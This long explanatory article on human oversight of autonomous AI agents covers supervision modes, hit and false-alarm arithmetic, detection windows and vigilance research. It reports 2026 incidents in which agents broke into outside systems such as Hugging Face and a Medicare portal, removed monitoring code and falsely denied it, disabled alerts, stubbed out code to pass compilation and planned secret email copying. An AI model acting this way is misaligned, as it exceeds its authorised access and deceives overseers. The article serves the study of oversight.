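# Human oversight of AI systems that work autonomously for long periods

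## What a supervisor does, and how detection is measured

Human oversight means having a person, the supervisor, monitor an automated system to notice its failures and deal with them. Pilots supervise autopilots, control room operators supervise chemical plants, and software engineers now supervise AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to take actions such as running code, changing files and sending messages. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) notes that laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective oversight where AI systems do high-risk work. It is less clear whether people can provide it, especially for agents that run for hours or days and are nearly always right.

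The supervisor's job is older than AI. Automation began around the 1940s, and the MIT engineer Sheridan argues in *Automation* that it has never replaced people, but has moved them from doing a task to supervising the machine that does it. He divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning the automatic operation, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* likens the arrangement to working through a talented assistant. Monitoring becomes the operator's main task, because the operator has to estimate the system's state before deciding whether to step in.

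A supervisor has to look for errors in work that someone or something else did, and mostly finds none, whereas a person who does the task by hand runs into many of its errors along the way. EDPS (2025), the data protection authority for the European Union's own institutions, counts oversight as effective only if the human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. Langer and colleagues divide effectiveness into reliable detection of errors and effective intervention. Detection has to come first, but it helps little if the supervisor can't then stop the failure.

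### Three ways to supervise

A supervisor can approve actions beforehand, watch during the run, or review the work afterwards.

When oversight works by approval, the system proposes an action and waits for the supervisor to accept it. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, works this way by default. Supervisors can prevent harmful actions by refusing them, but they must make a decision at every step, and long tasks have many steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about a million tool calls, each of which is one use of a tool by an agent. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% of those on highly complex ones. Anthropic's first explanation is that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

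Watching means that the agent acts without waiting for approval while the supervisor follows along and can interrupt. Experienced users of Claude Code tend to supervise this way. They approve less in advance and interrupt in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, which may well be right, but interruptions are a poor measure of caught failures. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. The study also doesn't count the failures that users missed while watching. People detect less the longer they watch for rare events, an effect called the vigilance decrement.

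Review happens after the agent has finished, so the supervisor can take time and see all of the work, and the agent does not have to wait. Any damage has already happened by then, so review suits work that people can undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, but the estimate relies on Claude itself classifying single calls out of context.

Most real arrangements mix the three. Agents also stop on their own to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks Claude Code does this more often than its users interrupt it. This helps when an agent recognizes that it is unsure, but it doesn't catch silent failures, where the work looks finished and correct even though it is wrong.

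The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that how much autonomy an agent has should be treated as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is.

### How long the systems now run

Most stretches of unaided work are still short. In Anthropic's data, the median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds. Turn length at the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat.

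Later figures from inside OpenAI are much larger, partly because people run many agents at once. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports OpenAI's count of 5.7 "agent workdays" per researcher per day, up from 0.5, where a workday is eight hours of continuous running. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at a time, and over 10% ran at least sixteen. At 5.7 workdays, agents do roughly 46 hours of work per researcher each day, so a researcher who spent a full eight-hour day only checking that work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it.

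The best-documented single case is a rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 50 automated workflows run over 11 days, with one engineer monitoring them and up to 64 instances of Claude working at a time. In a typical workflow, one instance wrote code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The two reviewing instances are an example of an automated monitor, which is software, often itself an AI model, that checks another system and blocks actions or raises alarms.

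Sumner could not approve each change by hand, because in the busiest hour the agents committed 695 changes, about one every five seconds. His work still covered all of Sheridan's functions. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude before any code existed. He then checked the outputs for problems and, when he found one, changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. About two minutes into the full run, several instances were issuing version-control commands that interfered with one another's work, so he had the workflow forbid those commands. Later, agents told to make the code compile began putting empty stand-ins in place of functions that would not compile. He added a rule for the critics to reject such workarounds, and a few hours later the agents had stopped using them.

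The system therefore ran unsupervised for much less than the full eleven days. The longest hands-off stretch was probably the first translation, which The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts at about two days.

Sumner merged the new code after the entire test suite passed on all platforms and he had checked that the tests were really running. He still lists 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and now did not, all since fixed. One came from a line that is harmless in Zig. The near-identical line in Rust is dropped from the version that users receive, but the developers' test version keeps it and works, so the failure was silent. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is an interested party, though his account is unusually candid. Unlike most long tasks, this one had an old program that showed what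 the right behaviour was and over a million automatic checks that compared the new program against it, which made it easier to supervise.

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for leading models. The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often quote it as the length of time an agent can run unattended. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on each task, fits a curve to the model's success rate against human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the result is not the length of time agents can act autonomously. Agents are typically several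 times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person five hours may take an agent far less time.

The time horizons of AI models have become long. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that METR's update of 20 November 2026 puts recent models at tasks of about one human work week. Faisal relies partly on a report in The Information; the update itself is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such figures describe benchmark performance, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing much shorter tasks in real research. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work.

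The more serious limit for a supervisor is that the time horizon is defined at 50% success. A model at its horizon fails half the time, and the failures are unevenly spread. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR publishes no horizon for 99% success because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The time horizon therefore doesn't help with tasks that a model nearly always gets right, which are the hardest to supervise.

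### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

A supervisor may have to approve or stop each action. Each action is either harmful or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes. Stopping a harmful action is a hit, and letting one through is a miss. Stopping a harmless action is a false alarm, and letting one through is correct.

The rates follow from these counts:

- The hit rate is the share of real failures that the supervisor notices, and the miss rate is the remainder, so the two add up to 100%.
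- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the supervisor wrongly treats as failures.
- Prevalence is the share of all checked events that are real failures.
- The share of alarms that are real is the number of hits divided by hits and false alarms together.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. The supervisor stops 6 of the harmful ones and 200 of the others.

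| | Stopped | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 6 (hits) | 4 (misses) | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 200 (false alarms) | 9,790 | 9,990 |
| All actions | 206 | 9,794 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The hit rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Although the false alarm rate is low, at 200 out of 9,990, or about 2%, only 6 of the supervisor's 206 stops were justified, or about 3%.

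Low prevalence does this. Write H for the hit rate, F for the false alarm rate and P for prevalence:

share of alarms that are real = (H × P) ÷ (H × P + F × (1 − P))

If 100 of the 10,000 actions were harmful instead of 10, the same supervisor with the same H and F would be right in about 23% of stops.

Overall accuracy is useless as a measure of detection. The supervisor in the table judged 9,796 actions correctly, or 98%. One who approved every action without reading it would score 99.9% and catch no failures.

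A hit rate also means little without the false alarm rate, because a supervisor can catch more failures simply by raising more alarms. Langer and colleagues therefore use signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell failures from harmless events) from response bias (how readily the person raises an alarm). In the textbook model, which assumes that the evidence for harmful and for harmless actions follows two bell curves of equal width, sensitivity is z(H) − z(F), where z converts the hit rate H or the false alarm rate F into a position on the standard bell curve. The figures in the table give a sensitivity of about 2.3. If the supervisor becomes more suspicious at the same sensitivity, so that the false alarm rate rises to 10%, the hit rate rises to about 85%, but there are some 1,000 needless stops. If the supervisor is instead reluctant to interrupt,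 with a false alarm rate of 0.2%, there are only 20 needless stops, but the hit rate drops to about 28%. Telling supervisors to be more careful may change only their response bias, while better information or more time to look can raise their sensitivity.

It also matters whether one counts actions or runs. If each action independently has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, 99.9% of actions are harmless, but about half of all 700-action runs contain at least one harmful action. Outside an experiment, the hit rate is usually unknown, because calculating it requires the total number of failures, including those nobody has found. Sumner's 19 regressions are the known misses of the whole process. They do not yield a hit rate without the number of errors that the tests and critics had a chance to catch and the number of misses still undiscovered.

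Researchers distinguish two ways that relying on a machine leads to misses. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its risk calls for, usually because it has been reliable. It shows when the system fails to give a warning and the person does not notice. Automation bias is accepting the system's output over evidence that contradicts it. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues therefore use missing advice to study complacency and wrong advice to study bias.

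None of these rates measures how quickly a supervisor detects a failure. A reviewer who discovers a day later that a database was deleted scores a hit, just like one who stopped the command. Anyone who relies on a supervisor therefore needs to know both what share of failures that person will catch and whether they will do so soon enough to prevent the harm.

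## Which failures must be caught, and how soon

Someone who sets up oversight of an AI agent should first list the ways the agent could fail, because failures differ in how visible they are and how much time they leave to respond. It helps to sort the list by what a supervisor would see and to note whether people could undo the damage from each failure.

### Five ways a failure can show

The easiest failure to notice is a visible stop, when the agent crashes, hangs or reports that it can't go on, because whoever is waiting for the work finds out without having to look. People can usually fix a stop by restarting the work, but stopping halfway can do damage if, for example, a chemical reaction is under way or half the records have moved to a new system. A stop can also lead people to discover a worse failure. On 4 July 2026, a software store inside OpenAI's research systems went down under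 heavy use by agents in a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report on that summer's events, staff investigating the outage found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store. The takeover had begun on 26 June.

Silent failures are much harder to notice, and the agent's report may be wrong. On 6 October, an OpenAI agent that was migrating code removed the part that monitors agents for misbehaviour. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026), the agent left this out of its completion report. Asked whether the monitoring was still there, it said it had not deleted any running monitor, but OpenAI says this was false. So a supervisor can't rely on asking the agent. People can normally correct a silent failure in a file or program once they find it, but this gets harder as other work builds on the error.

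In slow drift, no single step is wrong enough to stand out. Suppose a dosing pump loses 0.1% of its original flow each day. After 30 days it delivers 3% too little, but a supervisor who compares each day's reading only with the previous day's will miss this. A monthly calibration against a fixed reference would catch it. Recalibrating doesn't fix the batches already made, and if nobody knows when the drift became serious, all of them are suspect. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* lists gradual drift and weakening human monitoring among the ways people lose control of AI systems. None of the 2026 incidents below is a clear case of drift, perhaps because it seldom produces an event that anyone would report.

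An agent can also use a wrong method to reach a result that looks right. OpenAI's test agents were supposed to develop working attacks on software, but they searched for the solutions online. A reviewer who checked only the answers would have passed that work. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes another OpenAI model that downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. A second AI model grading its answers did not consistently flag the behaviour. People can discard such a result and redo the work, but they may not be able to reverse decisions already based on it. If the scoring program misses cheating during training, it rewards the model for cheating and makes it more likely to cheat again, as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out in an essay that Forlini quotes.

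Finally, an agent may complete its task but take an action beyond what anyone authorised. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes an OpenAI agent that, while researching medical spending in June, got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers Claude models that entered the real systems of three organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection. People can reverse some effects of such actions, for example by revoking a stolen password, but they can't take information back from someone who has read it. Knowles's *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (2026) reports that in March an engineer at Meta followed faulty guidance from an internal AI agent and exposed company and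 user data to employees who would not normally have access. Those employees may have read some of the data before the access was closed.

One incident can belong to several of these types. The access to the Medicare portal was both unauthorised and silent, since nothing stopped working. Supervision is safest when planned around the least visible type that applies.

### The detection window

The detection window is the time between the first observable sign of a failure and irreversible harm. Human oversight can prevent that harm only if

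time to notice + time to understand + time to act < detection window

The time to notice starts at the first observable sign, whether or not anyone is looking. The time to understand lasts until the supervisor knows enough to choose a response. The time to act includes the time the response needs to take effect. The times in these three examples are invented to illustrate how the sum works.

| Failure | Detection window | Notice | Understand | Act | Total | In time? |
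|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database, with a backup kept for 30 days | 30 days | 24 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours | 29 hours | Yes |
| Deleted database, no backup | None | 24 hours | 1 hour | 4 hours | 29 hours | No |
| Reactor that overheats in four minutes | 4 minutes | 1 minute | 2 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes | No |

With a backup, even a reviewer who looks only once a day can restore the database. But the backup contains only the entries made before it ran. If it ran at 2 a.m. and the agent deleted the database at 10 a.m., eight hours of new entries are permanently lost. The 30 days are also enough only if the loss is obvious. If the agent silently corrupts records instead of deleting them, every later backup copies the damage, and after 30 days the company discards the last good copy, so a supervisor who checks the data every two months could easily be too late.

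If an agent deletes data that has no backup, the harm is immediately irreversible. If the deletion is also the first observable sign of a problem, even a perfectly alert supervisor has no time to prevent the harm. The supervisor needs an earlier sign. If the agent has to propose the deletion and wait for approval, the supervisor can intervene for as long as the agent waits. The company could also back up the data first, or not give the agent permission to delete anything.

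In the reactor example, an alarm sounds when the temperature starts to rise, and the operator responds half a minute too late. A better alarm shortens only the time the operator takes to notice. Even an operator who noticed instantly would finish with just half a minute to spare, and only if nothing else went wrong. A four-minute window therefore calls for an independent safeguard, such as a pressure relief valve, that works even if both the AI system and its supervisor fail.

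The table treats noticing as certain, but supervisors miss things. Suppose that someone checks the work at regular intervals and has the same chance H of spotting the failure each time. If n checks fit into the window with enough time left to understand and act, then

chance of catching the failure in time = 1 − (1 − H)ⁿ

If the window is four days, checks are daily, and a person needs half a day to understand the failure and act, at least three checks will fit. If each check has a 60% chance of catching the failure, the chance of catching it in time is about 94%. The real figure is probably lower, because the formula assumes that the checks are independent. A person who accepted a plausible but wrong result on Monday will often accept it again on Tuesday for the same reason.

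### How long people took to notice in 2026

Companies have published enough about some of the year's incidents to compare the date of the failure with the date when someone noticed it.

| Incident | Date of failure | Date noticed | Who noticed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty guidance from a Meta agent led to exposed data | March | Within about two hours | Meta | Knowles |
| Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during tests | From April | 23–24 July | Anthropic, in a review of old test runs | Anthropic |
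| OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | Information Age |
| OpenAI model made a payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | OpenAI | Forlini |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets | 11–13 July | By 16 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI after an alert from a monitoring tool | OpenAI |
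| OpenAI agent turned off a monitor's alerts | 3 October | Same day | OpenAI | Mynavi News |
| OpenAI agent removed monitoring from code | 6 October | Same day | OpenAI | Mynavi News |
| OpenAI agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly, but never ran them | Some weeks before 18 November | By 18 November | OpenAI | Hindustan Times |

The Medicare access happened early on 19 June in Australia, which was still 18 June in Europe and America.

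The delays in the table were long more because nobody was looking than because anyone's attention lapsed. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. By the next day it had found all three incidents, even though they involved only six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. OpenAI, too, found the Medicare access only when it went back over what Information Age quotes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

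The organisations whose systems the agents entered mostly did no better at detecting the intrusions, with the exception of Hugging Face. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its agents had affected, and neither had noticed anything. The Australian government learned of the Medicare access from OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

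In one of Anthropic's cases, a Claude model published a harmful package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, while Anthropic learned of it only in the July review. Even the automatic removal came too late for 15 real systems that had already downloaded and run the package.

### When noticing was not enough

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before the Hugging Face intrusion. Around 26 May, an internal team observed agents with internet access that they weren't supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After the outage of 4 July, OpenAI took the compromised software store offline, then resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the public internet the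 next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the incident with its agents only on 20 July, after a new alert led its responders to Hugging Face credentials. The responders contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials.

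The detection window was 14 days, counted from the alert of 27 June, and OpenAI took 23 days to work out what its agents had done. One can object that this alert concerned an earlier compromise and that the window for the intrusion itself opened only on 8 July. On that count, the window was three days and OpenAI took twelve. On either count, the responders had time to act but did not understand what they were seeing. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsher, saying that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

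The Medicare case went wrong differently, because the people who noticed the failure could not fix the portal. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not write to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes the company as saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Its email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public and was not read for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the agent had got in. Only about five of those days came after OpenAI's email. When the supervisor has to pass a warning to another organisation, the test should include the time that takes.

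Same-day detection in October is a large improvement on all this. By then, Forlini reports, OpenAI had extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations. But according to Mynavi News, neither October incident reached the severity level at which OpenAI's systems automatically stop an agent.

### Failures missing from the table

Published incidents are a poor sample of failures. Companies that publish nothing are missing from the table, and six of its eight rows come from OpenAI, which in September introduced a voluntary framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. OpenAI may have more failures than other companies, or it may look harder for them and publish more of them.

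Wider counts of incidents do not measure how soon failures were noticed. Manifold Security lists 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, with a median of 70 days from the first harmful action to disclosure, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Disclosure can come long after discovery, as it did with Medicare. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Both companies sell security products, so they have an interest in the problem looking large.

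People seldom publish reports of failures they catch early, such as a harmful command that a supervisor refused. The email scripts that never ran are a rare exception. Leaving out early catches makes human oversight look worse than it is. Published reports also omit failures that nobody has found, which has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

Recent months also look better than they should, because the table leaves out failures that nobody had found by the end of November. A failure from 6 October could be included only if someone found it within 55 days. The cryptocurrency payment of 26 June and the earliest of Anthropic's incidents both took longer than that to discover, and any October failures that are equally hard to find would still be missing. The two same-day detections are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI now notices failures sooner, although its wider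 monitoring makes that plausible.

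## What a person notices in a long watch

A company could shorten delays like those of 2026 by having someone watch its agents live, but people detect less the longer they watch, an effect called the vigilance decrement. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, count this decline among the most replicated findings in applied cognitive psychology. Researchers still disagree about what causes it and how large it is outside the laboratory.

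### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes the Clock Test that Mackworth designed and published in 1948. Participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second, and had to report whenever it skipped a step. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or 1% of the steps, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 per half hour, or about 0.7%.

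After the first half hour, participants missed many more skips, and detection stayed low for the rest of the two-hour watch. Reference works commonly put the early drop at 10 to 15%. Other laboratories found similar or larger falls. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews some 75 years of this research and reproduces three curves from experiments with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%, and in the other two from roughly 70% to just over 50%. Even the best of these groups missed about 15% of the signals near the start.

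Mackworth also tried ways of stopping the decline. Participants who watched for half an hour and then rested for half an hour recovered fully. Others had to wait for telephone instructions while they watched, which made them worse overall, but their detection rose sharply when they received a single message after an hour encouraging them to try harder. Another group saw a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had warned them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but the warning made no difference.

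Shalev calls the telephone message motivating. Klein and Feltmate attribute its benefit to the interruption, and say that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The call both interrupted people and urged them to be attentive, and Shalev lists no condition with a neutral call, so the experiment can't show which mattered. The failure of the danger-zone warning gives some support to the interruption explanation.

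People also become slower, which uses up part of the detection window. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment by McCormack in which response times rose over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes.

### Fewer hits without worse discrimination

A supervisor's hit rate can fall during a watch because they get worse at telling harmful events from harmless ones (a drop in sensitivity) or because they become more reluctant to respond (a shift in response bias). Researchers usually write sensitivity, z(H) − z(F), as d′ ("d-prime"). They measure response bias by the criterion, which is the strength of evidence a person requires before responding. One measure of the criterion is −z(F), its distance above the average harmless event, so a higher value means more reluctance.

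Suppose a supervisor starts with a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Since z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.05) is −1.64, d′ is about 2.5. An hour later, the hit rate has fallen to 60%. The table gives three hypothetical ways this could happen.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Later, more reluctant | 60% | 1% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
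| Later, worse at discriminating | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Later, not looking a quarter of the time | 60% | 3.75% | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The reluctant supervisor can distinguish failures from normal operation as well as at the start, or very slightly better, but catches a quarter fewer failures. Someone who measured only hits could not tell this supervisor from one whose ability to make that distinction had declined. *Beyond detection rate* criticizes current vigilance research for relying largely on detection rates alone.

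Reluctance can be a reasonable response to rare failures. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. At the starting rates, a supervisor stops 8 harmful actions and about 500 harmless ones, and at the later, more reluctant rates, 6 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones. The share of stops that are justified rises from 1.6% to 5.7%, but the number of harmful actions that get through doubles from two to four.

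The psychologist Craig suggested in 1978 that people drift this way because they start out expecting too many signals. As they learn how rare signals are, they respond less, until the number of responses roughly matches the number of signals. According to Klein and Feltmate, his analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this idea. His explanation for the change in the criterion doesn't depend on fatigue.

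The last row of the table shows why lapses are so hard to measure. While looking, this supervisor performs exactly as at the start, with 80% hits and 5% false alarms. The supervisor looks elsewhere for a quarter of the time and makes no responses then, so both rates fall by a quarter. The calculation then gives a lower d′ and a stricter criterion, although neither changed while the supervisor was looking. Klein and Feltmate credit a 1963 paper by Jerison and Pickett with the idea that watchers may simply stop paying attention, but researchers have only recently begun to separate lapses properly from changes in d′ and criterion.

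### When discrimination itself gets worse

In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that as a watch went on, people needed stronger evidence before reporting a signal but could still tell signals from non-signals as well as before. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that this ability, measured as d′, did decline in a task using a clock whose hand briefly paused.

Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that discrimination declines when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard. He tested this with sounds played at 15 or 30 a minute over three 15-minute blocks. Some participants listened to bursts of noise for one that contained a tone, and could judge each burst on its own. Others heard a series of tones and had to notice when one was slightly louder, which meant remembering the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations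 of task and rate, but d′, the measure of discrimination, fell only for people who compared loudness at the fast rate.

In 1995 See and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a meta-analysis of 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, which included 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they divided the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the variation in the data. The average effect was 0.73 and the median was 0.55, and the great majority of conditions showed a decline. See and colleagues concluded that sensitivity declines in many more situations than Parasuraman's combination of speed and memory.

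The effect of speed depended on the task. See and colleagues distinguished sensory tasks, such as judging brightness or loudness, from cognitive ones that use letters, digits or other symbols. For sensory tasks that required a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest, 60 events a minute. For cognitive tasks that did not require one, it rose to about 0.5. In the other two combinations, it shrank modestly as events came faster. Checking an agent's commands against a remembered list of permitted actions probably falls into one of these, cognitive tasks with a remembered standard. But the experiments used much simpler material, such as blurred digits, so it would be rash to conclude that fast logs are harmless.

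Thomson and colleagues challenged the whole body of results in 2016. In many vigilance tasks, people make almost no false alarms to begin with. When they become more reluctant to respond, their hits fall but their false alarms can't fall much further, so the calculation shows a loss of discrimination. To demonstrate this, the researchers asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, some of the other words were lures that named animals without four legs, which caused more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to the four-legged animals with responses to these lures only, they found that people became more reluctant over time but discriminated no worse. When they also included the words for ordinary objects, which hardly anyone mistook for animals, the same people seemed to discriminate less well over time.

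Fraulini and colleagues objected in 2017 to both the theory and the method, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature. McCarley and Yamani used a better method in 2021. They varied the strength of the signals and plotted the chance of a response against it, early and late in the watch. A loss of sensitivity makes the curve's slope shallower, a stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, and lapses lower its top, because a person who isn't looking misses even the strongest signals. McCarley and Yamani found all three changes. But when Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to data from an earlier large study, they found that lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity.

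In a conference poster on a single task, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) also concluded against sensitivity loss. The evidence for growing reluctance is therefore strong and fairly general. The evidence for worse discrimination is weaker than the 1995 average suggests, since some of the studies behind that average may have mistaken reluctance or lapses for worse discrimination. Klein and Feltmate nevertheless reject the view that discrimination never declines, and want tasks reclassified using methods that avoid these errors.

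Detection can fall even when signals are more common than they were in Mackworth's study. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images that mostly lasted 0.8 seconds and responded to any that lasted 1.2 seconds. Between 10% and 20% of the images were targets, and detection still declined.

### Depletion, wandering or cost

Grier (2003) reports that people who perform vigilance tasks rate them as a substantial mental burden on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. Psychologists had long assumed that people missed things because watching was too easy and made them drowsy. The ratings instead support resource theory, which holds that continuous watching uses up limited mental resources faster than people can restore them. The theory explains why rest helps, and it predicts that detection will fall more on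 demanding tasks, which See and colleagues found for sensitivity.

On another account, people still have plenty of capacity but use it on other thoughts as their minds wander, perhaps because their control over their attention weakens. If so, a watcher should miss even obvious failures at some moments and notice things normally in between. The lapses that Román-Caballero and colleagues found fit this account better than they fit a general dulling of perception.

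People may also remain able to keep watching but become less willing to make the effort. On this view, staying on task gets harder as fatigue grows, so people lower their standards to save effort. A good enough reason to try should then restore performance without rest. Mackworth's telephone call seems to be an example, unless it helped by interrupting the watch. High workload ratings don't distinguish this account from resource theory, because watching is hard work in both.

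Jumping spiders, like humans, get worse at detecting targets over time. In a 2019 comparison by Melrose and colleagues, the humans' detection rate fell from about 80% to 70% over three periods of roughly four minutes each, and the spiders' fell from 57% to 40%. In a follow-up, caffeine reduced the spiders' decline. Boredom among student participants is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although the mechanism may differ between the two species. Dolphins, however, kept detecting target sounds for at least 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with half the brain at a time.

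Sharpe and colleagues suspect that biology limits human attention in a way that effort and training can't overcome, but they acknowledge that the question is still open. Klein and Feltmate expect no single explanation to be enough, since several processes can operate together in different proportions.

### Two hours with four drones

A simulation at the University of Central Florida tested these ideas on work more like a real supervisor's. For two hours, 131 students each managed four simulated drones, with about two tasks arriving every minute. In one main task, they counted green diamonds among other shapes. In the other, they checked whether software had correctly marked enemy tanks, which differed only slightly from friendly ones in their dimensions and gun barrel length. The software recommended an answer for every image, and the student confirmed or changed it. The software was right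 86.7% of the time for 67 of the students and 60% of the time for the other 64.

The table shows how accuracy on the tank task changed relative to the first 15 minutes, as effect sizes (d). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Minutes into the watch | Software right 86.7% of the time | Software right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.79 | −0.29 |
| 30–45 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
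| 45–60 | −0.09 | −0.62 |
| 60–75 | −0.47 | −0.53 |
| 75–90 | −1.02 | −1.04 |
| 90–105 | −0.37 | −1.99 |
| 105–120 | +0.12 | +0.17 |

With the less reliable software, accuracy held for about 45 minutes, fell for the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes. In standard laboratory tasks, most of the fall comes within the first 20 to 30 minutes. The variety of the work may have delayed it here. Accuracy on the diamonds, which were easier, dipped during the first hour but largely recovered in the second. Students also left more images unprocessed after the first 45 minutes.

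A strict version of resource theory does not easily explain the late recovery, because nobody had rested. The students could see on a map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, so they probably made a final effort. They did not find the work especially heavy, rating its load at about 32 out of 100 with the reliable software and 40 with the unreliable software. The experimenters suggest that even a light load slowly drained the students' resources, and that motivation made up for the shortage at the end. This explanation needs its own test, because combining two theories makes it possible to fit almost any pattern of performance.

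Each 15-minute period contained only seven to nine images of each kind, which may account for some of the jumps between neighbouring rows. The experiment measured overall accuracy rather than d′, so it can't show whether the students discriminated less well or changed their criterion. Over time, the students accepted the software's tank recommendations less often, although the experimenters had expected tired people to rely on the software more.

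### Laboratory and workplace

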